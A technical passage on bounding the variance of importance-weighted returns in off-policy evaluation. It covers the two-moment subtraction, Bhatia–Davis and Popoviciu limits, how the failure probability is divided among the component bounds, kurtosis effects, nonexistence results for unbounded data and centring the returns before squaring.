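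Tighter bounds on the two averages give a tighter interval for the variance. Suppose the analyst decides in advance to use the tail switch for both, applying the empirical Bernstein inequality to ρ(1 − G) and ρ(1 − G²). If the sample variances match their true values, the half-widths fall to 0.0053 for the mean and 0.0094 for the second moment. The interval for the variance is then [0.015, 0.050], with a half-width of 0.0094 + 1.48 × 0.0053 = 0.017. This interval is about a quarter as wide as the original, using the same 10,000 episodes.

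### The dependency problem

The two-moment interval is wider than it needs to be, even with good bounds for both averages. The cause is the dependency problem, a standard term in interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. If x lies in [0, 1], then x − x is 0, but subtracting the interval [0, 1] from itself gives [−1, 1] because the calculation lets the two occurrences of x take different values.

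Ferson, Ginzburg and colleagues demonstrate the problem for variances in *Exact Bounds on Finite Populations of Interval Data*, which studies measurements with known error limits rather than random samples. If two measurements each lie somewhere between 0 and 1, their variance is (x₁ − x₂)²/4, which can be anything from 0 to 0.25. Calculating with intervals, the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean gives [−1, 1], which is eight times too wide. Averaging the squared deviations from the mean gives [0, 1], which is still four times too wide. The interval calculation is exact for an average, where each measurement appears only once, but both variance formulas use each measurement more than once.

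Ferson and colleagues also prove that finding the exact upper limit of the variance from many such measurements is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that works in every case. They take this as evidence that no formula for the variance avoids the repetition. Bounding σ² from two moments involves only two uncertain numbers, so it is easy to check which pairs of values the subtraction has combined.

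In the two-action example, the lower variance bound combines a second moment of 0.553 with a mean of 0.767. No distribution has these moments, because a second moment cannot be less than the squared mean, which here is 0.588. The upper bound combines a second moment of 0.607 with a mean of 0.713. A distribution of returns between 0 and 1 could have both, but the sample would then have to underestimate the second moment by 0.0266 and overestimate the mean by the same amount, which is unlikely.

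In this example the two errors always go in the same direction, since the first action has both the larger weighted return and the larger weighted square. If that action makes up 51.9% of the recorded episodes instead of 50%, the weighted returns average 0.767 and the weighted squares average 0.602. The estimated variance is then 0.602 − 0.767², or about 0.014. If it makes up 48.1%, the averages are 0.713 and 0.558, and the estimated variance is about 0.049. So when the estimated mean is off by the full half-width of its interval, the estimated variance is off by less than 0.02. The two-moment interval allows for an error of 0.066, because two separate intervals don't account for how the errors are related.

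The same loss occurs without importance weights. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2025), in *Sharp Empirical Bernstein Inequalities for the Variance of Bounded Random Variables*, analyse the two-moment subtraction for ordinary data between 0 and 1. They consider it a natural starting point but a suboptimal method. In large samples, the width of the second moment's interval depends on the variance of X², where X is an observation. If the analyst knew μ and could average (X − μ)² directly, the width would depend on the variance of (X − μ)² instead. The difference between these two variances is

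Var(X²) − Var((X − μ)²) = 4μ · E[X(X − μ)²],

which is never negative when X is never negative. For data spread uniformly between 0 and 1, Var(X²) is 4/45 and Var((X − μ)²) is 1/180, a ratio of 16. Widths are proportional to the square root, so the second moment's interval is four times as wide as the ideal interval for the variance, before the mean's interval adds anything.

Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas compared the subtraction with their own bounds, which average squared deviations from a running estimate of the mean. Their bounds were clearly tighter in simulations with uniform data and with data from two beta distributions. The factor of four does not carry over directly to off-policy data, where the importance ratios add scatter, but subtracting a suitable constant from the returns before squaring them can still recover much of the loss.

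### Limits that need no more data

Some values of σ² are impossible whatever the data, so cutting them from the interval removes some of its excess width. An interval that contained the true variance will still contain it.

The simplest option is to clip the interval at zero. This changes only the lower bound, and a lower bound of zero is vacuous, so the interval looks sensible but the analyst learns nothing new. With Hoeffding's inequality, the lower bound in the two-action example would rise above zero only at about 42,000 episodes.

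Clipping a point estimate at zero, however, can bias it upward. Chandak and colleagues construct an unbiased estimate of σ² by splitting the episodes into two halves and multiplying the halves' average weighted returns to estimate the squared mean. In their two-episode example, where the true variance is zero, the estimate is −2 if both episodes contain the rewarded action, 1 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. Its expected value is zero, which is correct, but replacing −2 with 0 raises the expected value to 0.5.

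An upper variance bound can also be negative. When it is, at least one of the component bounds must be wrong, either by chance or because of a false assumption, such as incorrect action probabilities for β. Reporting a variance of zero would hide the error.

For the upper bound, Popoviciu's inequality gives a limit that depends only on the range of returns:

σ² ≤ (G_max − G_min)²/4.

The variance reaches this limit when the return is G_min half the time and G_max the other half. For returns between 0 and 1, the limit is 0.25.

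The Bhatia–Davis inequality also takes the mean into account. Since G lies between G_min and G_max, the product (G_max − G)(G − G_min) is never negative, and neither is its average. Multiplying out and rearranging gives

σ² ≤ (G_max − μ)(μ − G_min).

The right-hand side is largest when μ is in the middle of the range, where it equals Popoviciu's limit, and it falls to zero at either end. Because μ is uncertain, the analyst has to use the largest value of the right-hand side over the mean's interval. If the interval contains the middle of the range, this is Popoviciu's limit. Otherwise, it is the value at the end of the interval closer to the middle.

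The table compares the upper bounds for the two-action example, using Hoeffding's inequality throughout and setting the sample averages to their true values.

| Episodes | Two-moment | Bhatia–Davis | Popoviciu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.622 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.234 | 0.226 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.098 | 0.204 | 0.25 |
| 100,000 | 0.053 | 0.196 | 0.25 |

Popoviciu's limit is useful when there are too few data to estimate the mean precisely, or when the importance ratios are enormous. In the ten-step example, where Hoeffding's half-width was 148 million, it is the only upper bound left. An upper bound equal to this limit is vacuous, because the analyst knew it before seeing any data.

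When returns lie between 0 and 1 and L is at least 0.5, the Bhatia–Davis inequality bounds the variance by L − L², while the two-moment bound is U₂ − L². Bhatia–Davis is therefore tighter whenever L, the lower bound on the mean, is less than U₂, the upper bound on the second moment. In this example, it remains tighter until about 1,100 episodes. With more data, the two-moment bound keeps falling towards 0.0324, while the Bhatia–Davis bound cannot go below 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.1924.

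The Bhatia–Davis limit needs no extra failure probability in a two-sided variance interval, which already uses both ends of the mean's interval. A one-sided upper bound for non-negative returns uses only the lower end, L. If the mean is in the lower half of the range of returns, Bhatia–Davis also needs the upper end, and the analyst has to set aside some failure probability for it.

Bhatia–Davis helps most when returns are concentrated at the two extremes. One of the two insulin controllers described at the start scores 1 on 74 days out of 100 and 0 on the rest, so its variance is 0.1924. Because each return equals its own square, the mean and the second moment are equal. With the same half-width of 0.0266, both lie in [0.713, 0.767]. The subtraction doesn't use this equality and gives [0.126, 0.258], whose upper end is above Popoviciu's limit. Bhatia–Davis lowers the upper end to 0.204.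 If the analyst also knows in advance that the score is always 0 or 1, then σ² = μ(1 − μ) exactly, and the mean's interval alone gives [0.179, 0.204].

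## Dividing the failure probability among the bounds

The two-moment interval combines up to four one-sided bounds. If each bound fails with probability at most 0.05/4, as in the running example, the whole interval holds with probability at least 95%.

### Why the failure probabilities add

Take returns that are never negative, with the mean's interval clipped at zero. Suppose that U₂ is at least the second moment and that L is at most μ. Then L² is at most μ², so

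U₂ − L² ≥ E_π[G²] − μ² = σ².

The upper variance bound can therefore be wrong only if U₂ is too low or L is too high. Similarly, the lower variance bound can be wrong only if L₂ is too high or U is too low. If the interval misses σ², at least one of the four components has failed.

The union bound says that the chance of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their chances. So

Pr(interval misses σ²) ≤ Pr(U₂ fails) + Pr(L fails) + Pr(L₂ fails) + Pr(U fails).

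Theorem 4 of Chandak and colleagues guarantees the interval's coverage if the four failure probabilities add up to at most δ. They introduce it with δ/2 for each end of the variance interval, but the proof uses only the total. With δ = 0.05, an analyst who worries mainly about high variance could give 0.04 to the upper end and 0.01 to the lower.

All four bounds can be computed from the same episodes. Their errors are then closely related, but the union bound holds under any dependence. Splitting the episodes, as for the unbiased point estimate of σ², would make the bounds looser. Even if all four failures were independent, the failure probability allowed for each bound would rise only from 0.0125 to 0.0127, while halving the episodes behind a bound makes its half-width 41% larger.

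### How many bounds each task needs

With non-negative returns, an upper bound on the variance requires U₂ and L, a lower bound requires L₂ and U, and a two-sided interval requires all four.

If returns can be negative, either end of the mean's interval may determine the bound on the squared mean, so a one-sided variance bound needs three component bounds. A two-sided interval still needs four, because both of its ends use the same interval for the mean, and the failure probability of each bound is counted only once. Subtracting G_min from every return makes the returns non-negative, so a one-sided bound again needs only two components. But this shift can move the mean away from zero, which makes the variance bound more sensitive to errors in the mean.

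Chandak and colleagues give separate algorithms for the upper and lower variance bounds. Each assigns δ/2 to the second moment and δ/4 to each side of the mean, which is valid for returns of either sign. When returns are non-negative, the upper variance bound uses only the lower bound on the mean, L, and not the upper bound, U. Reassigning U's δ/4 to L would bring L about 8% closer to the mean estimate at δ = 0.05.

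Each algorithm gives a one-sided bound. If an analyst runs both at the same δ and reports the results as a single interval, the guaranteed confidence is only 1 − 1.5δ, because the two second-moment bounds use δ/2 each and the shared interval for the mean uses another δ/2. Running both algorithms at 2δ/3 brings the total failure probability back to δ.

### What the division costs

Hoeffding's half-width is proportional to √ln(1/δ). Dividing δ equally among k bounds multiplies each half-width by

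√( 1 + ln k / ln(1/δ) ).

The number of episodes needed for a given half-width is multiplied by the square of this factor. The table shows the increases at δ = 0.05 relative to a single bound that uses all of δ.

| Bounds sharing δ | Failure probability of each | Increase in half-width | Extra episodes for the same half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (upper variance bound) | 0.025 | 11% | 23% |
| 4 (two-sided interval) | 0.0125 | 21% | 46% |
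| 40 (intervals for 10 policies) | 0.00125 | 49% | 123% |
| 4,000 (intervals for 1,000 policies) | 0.0000125 | 94% | 277% |

The relative cost is lower when δ is already small. At δ = 0.001, four bounds need only 20% more episodes than one.

The empirical Bernstein inequality of Maurer and Pontil already divides its failure probability internally, to allow for error in the sample variance. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas point out that a carefully designed internal division adds no extra width in large samples. Using four bounds instead of one increases the inequality's scatter term by 17% and its range term by 38%.

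Simulations in *Sharp Matrix Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2024) give some idea of how much dividing the failure probability widens a bound in smaller samples. They compare two inequalities for random matrices with an ideal bound that requires the true variance. At 1,000 observations, the inequality that uses a union bound was 59% wider than the ideal, and the one that avoids it was 10.5% wider. At 100,000 observations, the figures were 7% and 0.7%. The two inequalities also differ in other ways, so dividing the failure probability explains only part of the gap.

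### Unequal shares

Equal shares are not always best. Let δ₁ be the share of the mean's lower bound and δ₂ the share of the second moment's upper bound. With Hoeffding's inequality, the half-width of the upper variance bound is approximately

A√ln(1/δ₁) + B√ln(1/δ₂), with δ₁ + δ₂ = δ.

Here A is 2μ times the range of ρG, divided by √(2n), and B is the range of ρG² divided by √(2n). At the best division, moving a tiny amount of failure probability from one bound to the other changes nothing, so the two slopes are equal:

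A / (δ₁√ln(1/δ₁)) = B / (δ₂√ln(1/δ₂)).

Rearranging gives

δ₁/δ₂ = (A/B) · √( ln(1/δ₂) / ln(1/δ₁) ).

Logarithms change slowly, so the square root is usually close to 1 and the shares are roughly proportional to A and B.

In the two-action example, both ranges are 1.8 and 2μ is 1.48, so A is 1.48 times B. Dividing 0.05 in proportion to A and B gives 0.030 to the mean and 0.020 to the second moment, close to the exact optimum of 0.031 and 0.019. The optimal division makes the half-width only 0.3% smaller than equal shares do. The published division gives 0.0125 to the mean's lower bound and 0.025 to the second moment. Because the mean should get the larger share in this example, the published division makes the half-width about 5% larger than equal shares do.

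Even if A were ten times B, the best division would save only about 6%, and at δ = 0.05 the saving cannot exceed 10%. *Bounded-Error Quantum Simulation via Hamiltonian and Lindbladian Learning* (2025) has a similar sum of two error terms. It also recommends giving the dominant term a larger share, and describes the improvement as slight.

The analyst must choose the division without checking which one gives the best bound on the data. Suppose an analyst computes the upper variance bound twice, once with shares of 0.049 and 0.001 and once with the shares reversed, and reports the lower result. That result can be wrong if either component fails at the 0.049 level, so the guaranteed limit on the failure probability rises from 5% to 9.8%.

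The split can safely depend on earlier data or on episodes kept out of the final calculation, such as the one-twentieth that Thomas and colleagues set aside to choose a truncation threshold. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas suggest tuning the split on artificial samples that resemble the real data, but report that an equal split generally works well for their variance bounds. Their large-sample theory uses a split that gives the bound on the mean a smaller share as the sample grows.

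### When failures overlap

For two events, the exact rule is

Pr(A or B) = Pr(A) + Pr(B) − Pr(A and B).

The union bound adds the bounds' failure probabilities without subtracting the chance that they fail together, so it overstates the risk whenever two bounds can fail together. In the two-action example with 10,000 episodes, the mean's lower bound is too high when the first action makes up more than 51.9% of the record, and the second moment's lower bound is too high when that share exceeds 52.3%. The second moment's bound therefore fails only when the mean's bound also fails, but the union bound counts both failures. The upper bounds' failures overlap in the same way, so the chance that any component fails is at most 0.025, half of what the analyst allowed.

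A component bound can also fail without making the variance interval wrong. In this example, when the mean's lower bound is slightly too high, the second moment's upper bound is also high, which more than compensates. The upper variance bound falls below the true 0.0324 only if the first action is taken in more than 56.6% of the episodes, which is 13 standard deviations above the expected 50%.

An analyst can't simply use this slack, because its size depends on the unknown distribution of the returns. Some failures never overlap, so the union bound adds no slack for them. In the same example, U₂ is too low only when the first action is rare, and L is too high only when it is common.

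### Joint regions for the two moments

A joint confidence region is a set of pairs (m, m₂) that contains the true pair of mean and second moment with probability at least 1 − δ. The variance interval runs from the smallest to the largest value of m₂ − m² in the set. Only the claim that the region contains the true pair can fail, so δ does not need to be divided between the moments. The region can also exclude pairs whose values are implausible together given the data, which reduces the dependency problem.

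Betting can produce such a region. For each candidate pair, the gambler bets on both averages at once, and each episode multiplies the wealth by

1 + ℓ₁(ρG − m) + ℓ₂(ρG² − m₂).

The stakes follow the same rules as when betting on a single mean, and the region consists of the pairs for which wealth stays below 1/δ. Ryu and Wornell (2024), in *Gambling-Based Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Vectors*, developed a general method of this kind for averages of several bounded quantities. In their simulations, the regions were tighter than those from existing methods. However, the method requires observations with known bounds, so very large importance ratios are still a problem.

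Under a normal approximation, a joint region for the two moments could narrow the interval for the variance. In the two-action example with 10,000 episodes, a standard 95% ellipse for the two moments gives an interval with a half-width of about 0.011, compared with about 0.036 from separate 97.5% intervals for each moment. The difference is this large because the errors in the two averages always move together in this example. Neither method guarantees coverage.

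An older theorem in *Sequential Estimation Methods from Inclusion Principle* (2012) gives a joint region for the mean and variance of a bounded variable, with guaranteed coverage. The region excludes every pair that violates the Bhatia–Davis inequality. But the theorem's conditions contain ln(4/δ), the same logarithm as in a four-way division, so it does not avoid the looser bounds that come from dividing δ. It is also designed for ordinary data, so applying it to weighted returns would bound their variance under β instead of σ².

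### Several policies at once

For the variance intervals of ten policies all to hold with probability 95%, an analyst must divide the total failure probability of 0.05 among 40 bounds, four per policy. The same correction applies if the analyst computes ten upper bounds and reports only the lowest, because this selection favours bounds that are too low by chance.

Claims made separately can each have their own failure probability δ. *RubricWorld* (2026), which certifies edits to the rubrics that language models use for grading, divides δ only among the statements about a single edit. A joint claim about several rounds of edits must divide δ among the statements in all of those rounds. When there are many statements, it helps to list the failure probability assigned to each. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) includes a "delta ledger" that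 lists the failure probability of every component and divides the shares again by the number of cases it certifies. The total is at most 3δ/4, so the ledger also shows that at least a quarter of δ is unused.

The total failure probability of a method that is run repeatedly is easy to underestimate. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh presented an algorithm that returns a policy with unacceptably low performance with probability at most δ, and a version that runs it repeatedly. The paper originally gave 2δ as the bound on the failure probability over k rounds. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected this to min(1, kδ). For ten rounds at δ = 0.05, the corrected bound is 50%. If the rounds were independent, the bound would be about 40%, but they share training data, and Thomas left open whether the lower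 bound still holds.

Another option is to choose one policy using part of the data and test only that policy on the rest. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) recommends this way of avoiding the multiple-comparisons problem. The test can then use all of δ, but it has fewer episodes. With Hoeffding's inequality and half the data held out for the test, the bound is tighter than one corrected for K policies when K exceeds k/δ, where k is the number of components per policy. For upper variance bounds at δ = 0.05, this threshold is 40 policies. If a fifth of the data is enough for choosing the policy, the held-out test gives a tighter bound with as few as three candidates.

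This comparison leaves out the risk of choosing badly from a small sample. *SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) compared the approaches on a text-message experiment at a large technology company, with 2,949 candidate policies. A policy had to improve customer retention without raising costs by more than 50%, and the permitted error rate was 10%. Correcting for every policy and both outcomes makes the main term of the bound roughly twice as large as it would be for one policy and one outcome.

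Their own method adds random noise while screening the policies, so that no single record has much influence on which ones pass. It then reduces the failure probability to account for the screening and divides it among only the policies that passed. With 12,000 records and guaranteed coverage, it found an acceptable policy in 99% of simulations, compared with at most 34% for either data splitting or correcting for all the policies.

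Cho and colleagues also tested a correction that uses the estimated correlations between policies. It is less conservative than the union bound, but its coverage is only approximate. With 500 records or fewer, combining these approximate bounds with data splitting led to error rates as high as 44%. All of their bounds concern mean outcomes, so adding a limit on the variance would require at least two more components for every policy that survives the screening.

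## Why a variance is harder to bound than a mean

An interval for the mean return needs one or two component bounds, while the two-moment interval for the variance needs two to four. The variance interval was also much wider in the two-action example. But part of this difficulty comes from the method, not the variance itself. If returns lie between 0 and 1, an ideal interval for the variance is narrower than one for the mean. If returns have no known limits, a lower bound is possible for the variance but not for the mean.

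### A squared mean needs two episodes

Suppose a policy flips a coin before each episode to decide which of two other policies to follow. Its mean return is the average of their means, because a mean is linear in the distribution of returns. A variance is not linear. If one of the two policies always earns 0 and the other always earns 1, each has a variance of zero, but the coin-flipping policy has a variance of 0.25. More generally, a policy that follows the first with probability 1 − ε and the second with probability ε has variance

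(1 − ε)σ₁² + εσ₂² + ε(1 − ε)(μ₁ − μ₂)².

Because of the last term, the variance is not linear in the distribution of returns. The average of any function of a single return is linear, so no such function can be an unbiased estimate of the variance. An unbiased estimate would have to average zero for each of the two constant policies, but then it would also average zero for the coin-flipping policy, whose variance is 0.25. The mean doesn't have this problem, since a single weighted return ρG is an unbiased estimate of μ.

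An obvious way to estimate σ² from n episodes is the plug-in estimate, which puts the average weighted return m in place of the unknown mean:

(1/(n − 1)) · Σᵢ ρᵢ(Gᵢ − m)².

Chandak and colleagues show that this estimate is consistent (it converges to σ²) but biased at finite sample sizes. The average m includes ρᵢGᵢ from the same episode, so multiplying out the formula produces terms with ρᵢ² and ρᵢ³, and the extra factors of ρ introduce bias. In the two-action example, the plug-in estimate is too high by 0.371/(n − 1) on average. With ten episodes, the average estimate is more than double the true variance of 0.0324, but with 10,000 it is only about 0.1% too high.

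Their double-sampling estimate avoids these terms by splitting the data into two halves and multiplying the average weighted returns of the halves. Because the halves are independent, the expected value of the product is exactly μ².

The drawback is that the estimate can be negative. In Chandak and colleagues' two-episode example, the true variance is zero, but the estimate is −2 when both episodes contain the rewarded action, because the weighted squares average 2 and the product of the two halves' mean estimates is 2 × 2 = 4. They regard this as expected behaviour for importance sampling, which can also put an estimated mean outside the possible range of returns.

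Negative variance estimates are avoidable, however. For two independent episodes, the quantity

ρ₁ρ₂(G₁ − G₂)²/2

is never negative, and multiplying it out shows that its average under β is E_π[G²] − μ² = σ². The table compares the three estimates in the two-episode example.

| Recorded actions | Probability | Plug-in | Double sampling | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rewarded | 1/4 | 4 | −2 | 0 |
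| One of each | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Neither rewarded | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The squared difference is always exact here, but it multiplies two importance ratios. In the ten-step example, one ratio could reach 10¹⁰, so the product could reach 10²⁰.

Bias is a minor problem for confidence intervals because it shrinks in proportion to 1/n, much faster than the half-widths, which shrink in proportion to 1/√n. The two-moment interval also doesn't need an unbiased estimate of σ², because it bounds two ordinary means and then combines them. But because the variance is not linear in the return distribution, the analyst still has to bound a second quantity and divide the failure probability between the two bounds.

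### Kurtosis and the fourth moment

The precision of an estimated mean depends on the variance of the data. The precision of an estimated variance depends on the fourth moment, which is much more sensitive to extreme values. For n episodes generated by π itself, the sample variance s² has variance

Var(s²) ≈ σ⁴(κ − 1)/n, where κ = E_π[(G − μ)⁴]/σ⁴.

The kurtosis κ is high when most of the variance comes from a few returns far from the mean. The standard error of s², as a fraction of σ², is about √((κ − 1)/n).

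A variance is in squared units, so we compare the standard deviation σ with the mean instead. Dividing a small error in σ² by 2σ gives approximately the corresponding error in σ. The standard error of the estimated standard deviation is therefore about σ√(κ − 1)/(2√n), where κ is the kurtosis, while that of the mean is σ/√n. So the standard deviation is harder to estimate than the mean only if κ is above 5.

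| Distribution of returns | Kurtosis | Episodes for a 10% standard error in σ² | Error in σ relative to error in μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.8 | 80 | 0.45 |
| Normal | 3 | 200 | 0.71 |
| Two-action example under π | 8.1 | 710 | 1.33 |
| Exponential | 9 | 800 | 1.41 |
| 1 in 99% of episodes, otherwise 0 | 98 | 9,700 | 4.9 |

The last row is the most worrying case for safety. If a policy fails once in a hundred episodes on average, all the variance in its returns comes from those failures. A record of 100 episodes has a 37% chance of containing no failures, in which case the sample variance is zero.

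The standard interval for a variance, based on the chi-squared distribution, is exact for normal data, which have a kurtosis of 3. If the returns are exponential, a nominal 95% lower bound from this method holds only about 79% of the time in large samples. More data cannot fix this, because the formula assumes a kurtosis of 3 at every sample size. Romano and Wolf, in *Explicit Nonparametric Confidence Intervals for the Variance with Guaranteed Coverage*, simulated this case with 60 observations and found 82% coverage.

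With data from β, the importance ratio enters as well. The variance of one weighted square ρG² is

E_β[ρ²G⁴] − (E_β[ρG²])² = E_π[ρG⁴] − (E_π[G²])².

In the two-action example this is 0.664 − 0.336 = 0.327, about ten times the variance of G² when π generates the data. The corresponding increase for the mean was fifteenfold, so reweighting does not always increase the variance by a larger factor for the second moment than for the mean.

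Importance sampling can make the second moment much harder to bound than the mean when π often earns high returns that β rarely earns. The largest ratios then belong to the largest returns, which are raised to the fourth power in the second moment's term, E_π[ρG⁴], but only squared in the mean's term, E_π[ρG²]. If two episodes have the same ratio and one has ten times the return of the other, the one with the higher return counts 100 times as much in the mean's term and 10,000 times as much in the second moment's.

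### Subtracting nearly equal numbers

When returns vary little around a mean far from zero, the second moment and the squared mean are both much larger than their difference, which is the variance. In the two-action example, the variance is 0.58 − 0.5476 = 0.0324, so a 1% error in the second moment alone would change the estimated variance by 18%.

To see how much this widens the interval, suppose that returns are spread uniformly between 0 and 1 and that π itself generated the data, so that importance weights don't affect the comparison. In large samples, the half-width of a good interval for an average is proportional to the standard deviation of a single observation. This standard deviation is 0.289 for the mean. For the variance, it would be 0.075 if the analyst knew μ and could average the centred squares (G − μ)².

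The two-moment interval adds the second moment's half-width to 2μ times the mean's. The standard deviation of G² is 0.298, so the corresponding figure is

0.298 + 2 × 0.5 × 0.289 = 0.587.

This is nearly eight times the figure for centred squares, so the two-moment interval needs about 62 times as much data to reach the same width. Splitting δ = 0.05 between the two components of an upper bound raises that factor to about 76.

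| Quantity bounded | True value | Width per observation | Width relative to true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.289 | 0.58 |
| Variance, from centred squares | 0.083 | 0.075 | 0.89 |
| Variance, from two moments | 0.083 | 0.587 | 7.0 |

Most of the excess comes from the dependency problem, since the two-moment interval ignores the correlation between G and G², which is 0.97 here.

Adding a constant to every return leaves the variance unchanged but makes the two-moment interval much wider relative to the one from centred squares. If the returns were uniform between 10 and 11, it would be about 163 times as wide.

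For the uniform distribution, however, the interval from centred squares is only about a quarter as wide as the interval for the mean. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas note that, for any data between 0 and 1, the variance of (G − μ)² is at most σ²(1 − σ²), which never exceeds σ². An ideal variance interval on this range is therefore never wider, in absolute terms, than an equally good interval for the mean.

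The order reverses for uniform returns when each standard deviation is divided by the quantity being bounded, giving 0.89 for the variance and 0.58 for the mean. Estimating the variance to within a given percentage therefore takes 2.4 times as much data as estimating the mean equally closely. This relative comparison is usually more informative because the absolute one depends on the units. If returns ran from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, the standard deviations would be 2.89 for the mean and 7.45 for the variance, and the variance would have the wider interval.

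The interval can still be wide without the subtraction. Maurer and Pontil also bounded the variance directly, without subtracting two moments. As Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas point out, this bound uses a worst-case limit for the variance of the squared deviations instead of estimating it. In large samples its half-width is proportional to 2σ, or 0.577 for uniform returns, which is almost as large as the two-moment figure.

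### Returns without a known range

All the bounds so far rely on some limit to the possible returns. Without one, a finite sample cannot rule out rare events with enormous effects. Suppose an analyst has 10,000 episodes, and one episode in ten million earns a return of ten million. The sample has a 99.9% chance of containing no such episode, yet these episodes raise the mean by about 1 and the variance by about ten million. The variance is more sensitive because it squares the extreme return. A return of about 3,200 at the same frequency would raise the variance by about 1 and the mean by only 0.0003.

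Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, turned this kind of argument into a theorem about the mean. As Romano and Wolf state it, if an interval is certain to be finite for even one distribution, its coverage can be arbitrarily close to zero for other distributions, even if every distribution under consideration has finite moments of all orders. A bad case can be built by mixing the first distribution with an outcome so rare that the sample almost certainly misses it, but so extreme that the new mean lies outside the interval the analyst would almost certainly report.

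Chen (2023) states in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* that a procedure with guaranteed 95% coverage for the mean of every such distribution must include any given number, such as zero or a million, at least 95% of the time, whatever the true distribution is. This holds even if the analyst can decide when to stop collecting data.

Upper bounds are a problem for the variance too, which Chen describes as "uncontrollable" from above. For any rule that computes an upper bound from the data, there are distributions for which the probability that the bound is correct is arbitrarily small.

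A lower bound on the variance is still possible. By the mixture formula, adding an event with probability ε cannot reduce the variance below (1 − ε)σ². A one-in-ten-million event can therefore raise the variance without limit, but can reduce it by at most a ten-millionth of its value. If returns have no limit on either side, the same event can move the mean any distance up or down, so the variance is easier to bound than the mean in this respect.

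A lower bound on the mean is possible if the data are known to be non-negative. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) develops tests that need only this condition, even if the data have no upper limit and infinite variance. Squared differences are never negative, so an analyst can bound the variance from below by grouping the episodes into independent pairs, computing ρ₁ρ₂(G₁ − G₂)²/2 for each pair, and applying any lower bound for the mean of non-negative data.

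In the two-action example, 10,000 episodes make 5,000 pairs. With a threshold of 1 fixed in advance and δ = 0.05, the truncated bound of Thomas and colleagues gives a lower bound on the variance of about 0.029 if the sample moments match their true values. The true variance is 0.0324, and the two-moment interval with Hoeffding's inequality had a lower end below zero. The example makes this approach look better than it would in long episodes, where products of two ratios would vary far more.

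*One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density* (Donoho, 1988) explains more generally why some quantities allow only one-sided bounds. For example, a sample can show with 95% confidence that a distribution has at least three peaks, but not that it has at most three, because further peaks could be too small to detect. Donoho's lower bound is the smallest value of the quantity among all distributions compatible with the data. Romano and Wolf apply the same principle to the variance, using a confidence band for the whole distribution. Without a known range, their upper bound is infinite, because the band always allows some probability beyond the largest observation.

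Assumptions other than a known range can also give an upper bound. For the mean, a known limit on the variance is enough, because, as *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (2019) points out, Chebyshev's inequality then gives a finite interval with guaranteed coverage. The same inequality works for the variance if the analyst knows a limit on the kurtosis. With 10,000 episodes from π and a kurtosis of at most 9, the true variance would be at most about 14% above the sample variance, with 95% confidence. But an analyst would rarely know the kurtosis of the returns from a policy that nobody has run.

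In off-policy evaluation the range of returns is usually known, so the theorem of Bahadur and Savage does not apply directly. If returns lie between 0 and 1, an unseen event with probability one in ten million under π can change the variance by at most about one ten-millionth. Importance weights bring back much of the problem, because an episode that is very rare under β can be common under π. In the ten-step example, the record almost certainly contained none of the episodes that π would produce.

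When the range is known and the weights are moderate, the difficulty lies in the lower bound on the variance. On average, squared deviations from an estimated mean overstate the variance by the square of the error in that mean. An upper bound remains valid without a correction for this error, but a lower bound needs one. In simulations, Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas compared their bounds with versions that used the true mean. The upper bounds were almost identical, while the lower bounds were clearly looser when the mean was unknown.

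## Centring the returns before squaring

Much of the two-moment interval's width comes from subtracting one large number from another of similar size. Subtracting a constant from every return before squaring shrinks both numbers without changing the variance.

### The fixed-centre identity

Let the centre a be any constant chosen independently of the data in the bound. Writing G − a as (G − μ) + (μ − a), squaring, and averaging under π gives

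E_π[(G − a)²] = σ² + 2(μ − a) · E_π[G − μ] + (μ − a)².

The middle term is zero because G averages μ. The reweighting identity, with f = (G − a)², turns the left side into an average over β's data. Therefore

σ² = E_β[ρ(G − a)²] − (μ − a)².

Setting a = 0 gives the two-moment identity. Setting a = μ removes the last term, so the variance becomes a single weighted mean. Chandak and colleagues state the case a = μ but use it only for the plug-in estimate. They build their bounds from the two moments. No published work seems to bound the variance of importance-weighted returns with a fixed centre, although the derivation is short.

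### An upper bound from one mean

The term (μ − a)² is never negative, so ignoring it can only make the result too large:

σ² ≤ E_β[ρ(G − a)²].

An upper confidence bound on this one mean is therefore also an upper bound on σ² for any value of a. It can use all of δ and needs no interval for μ.

In the two-action example with a = 0.74, the weighted square ρ(G − a)² is 1.8 × 0.06² = 0.0065 for the first action and 0.2 × 0.54² = 0.0583 for the second. These average 0.0324, the true variance. The analyst knows only that returns lie between 0 and 1 and ratios are at most 1.8, so the weighted squares could lie anywhere from 0 to 1.8 × 0.74², or 0.986. With 10,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's half-width is 0.012 and the upper bound is about 0.044, assuming as before that sample averages equal their true values.

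The two-moment route, with δ split into 0.025 for each of its two components, gives an upper bound of about 0.092. Its excess over the true variance is five times that of the centred upper bound, so it would need about 25 times as many episodes to match it. The centred upper bound is tighter because it avoids the error in the mean, has a smaller range and uses the whole of δ.

### The lower bound

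A lower bound on the variance must subtract the largest plausible value of (μ − a)². If the mean's interval is [L, U], then μ is at most d = max(|L − a|, |U − a|) from the centre a. Subtracting d² from a lower bound on E_β[ρ(G − a)²] therefore gives a lower bound on the variance. Truncating the upper tail is valid here without any shift because the weighted squares are never negative.

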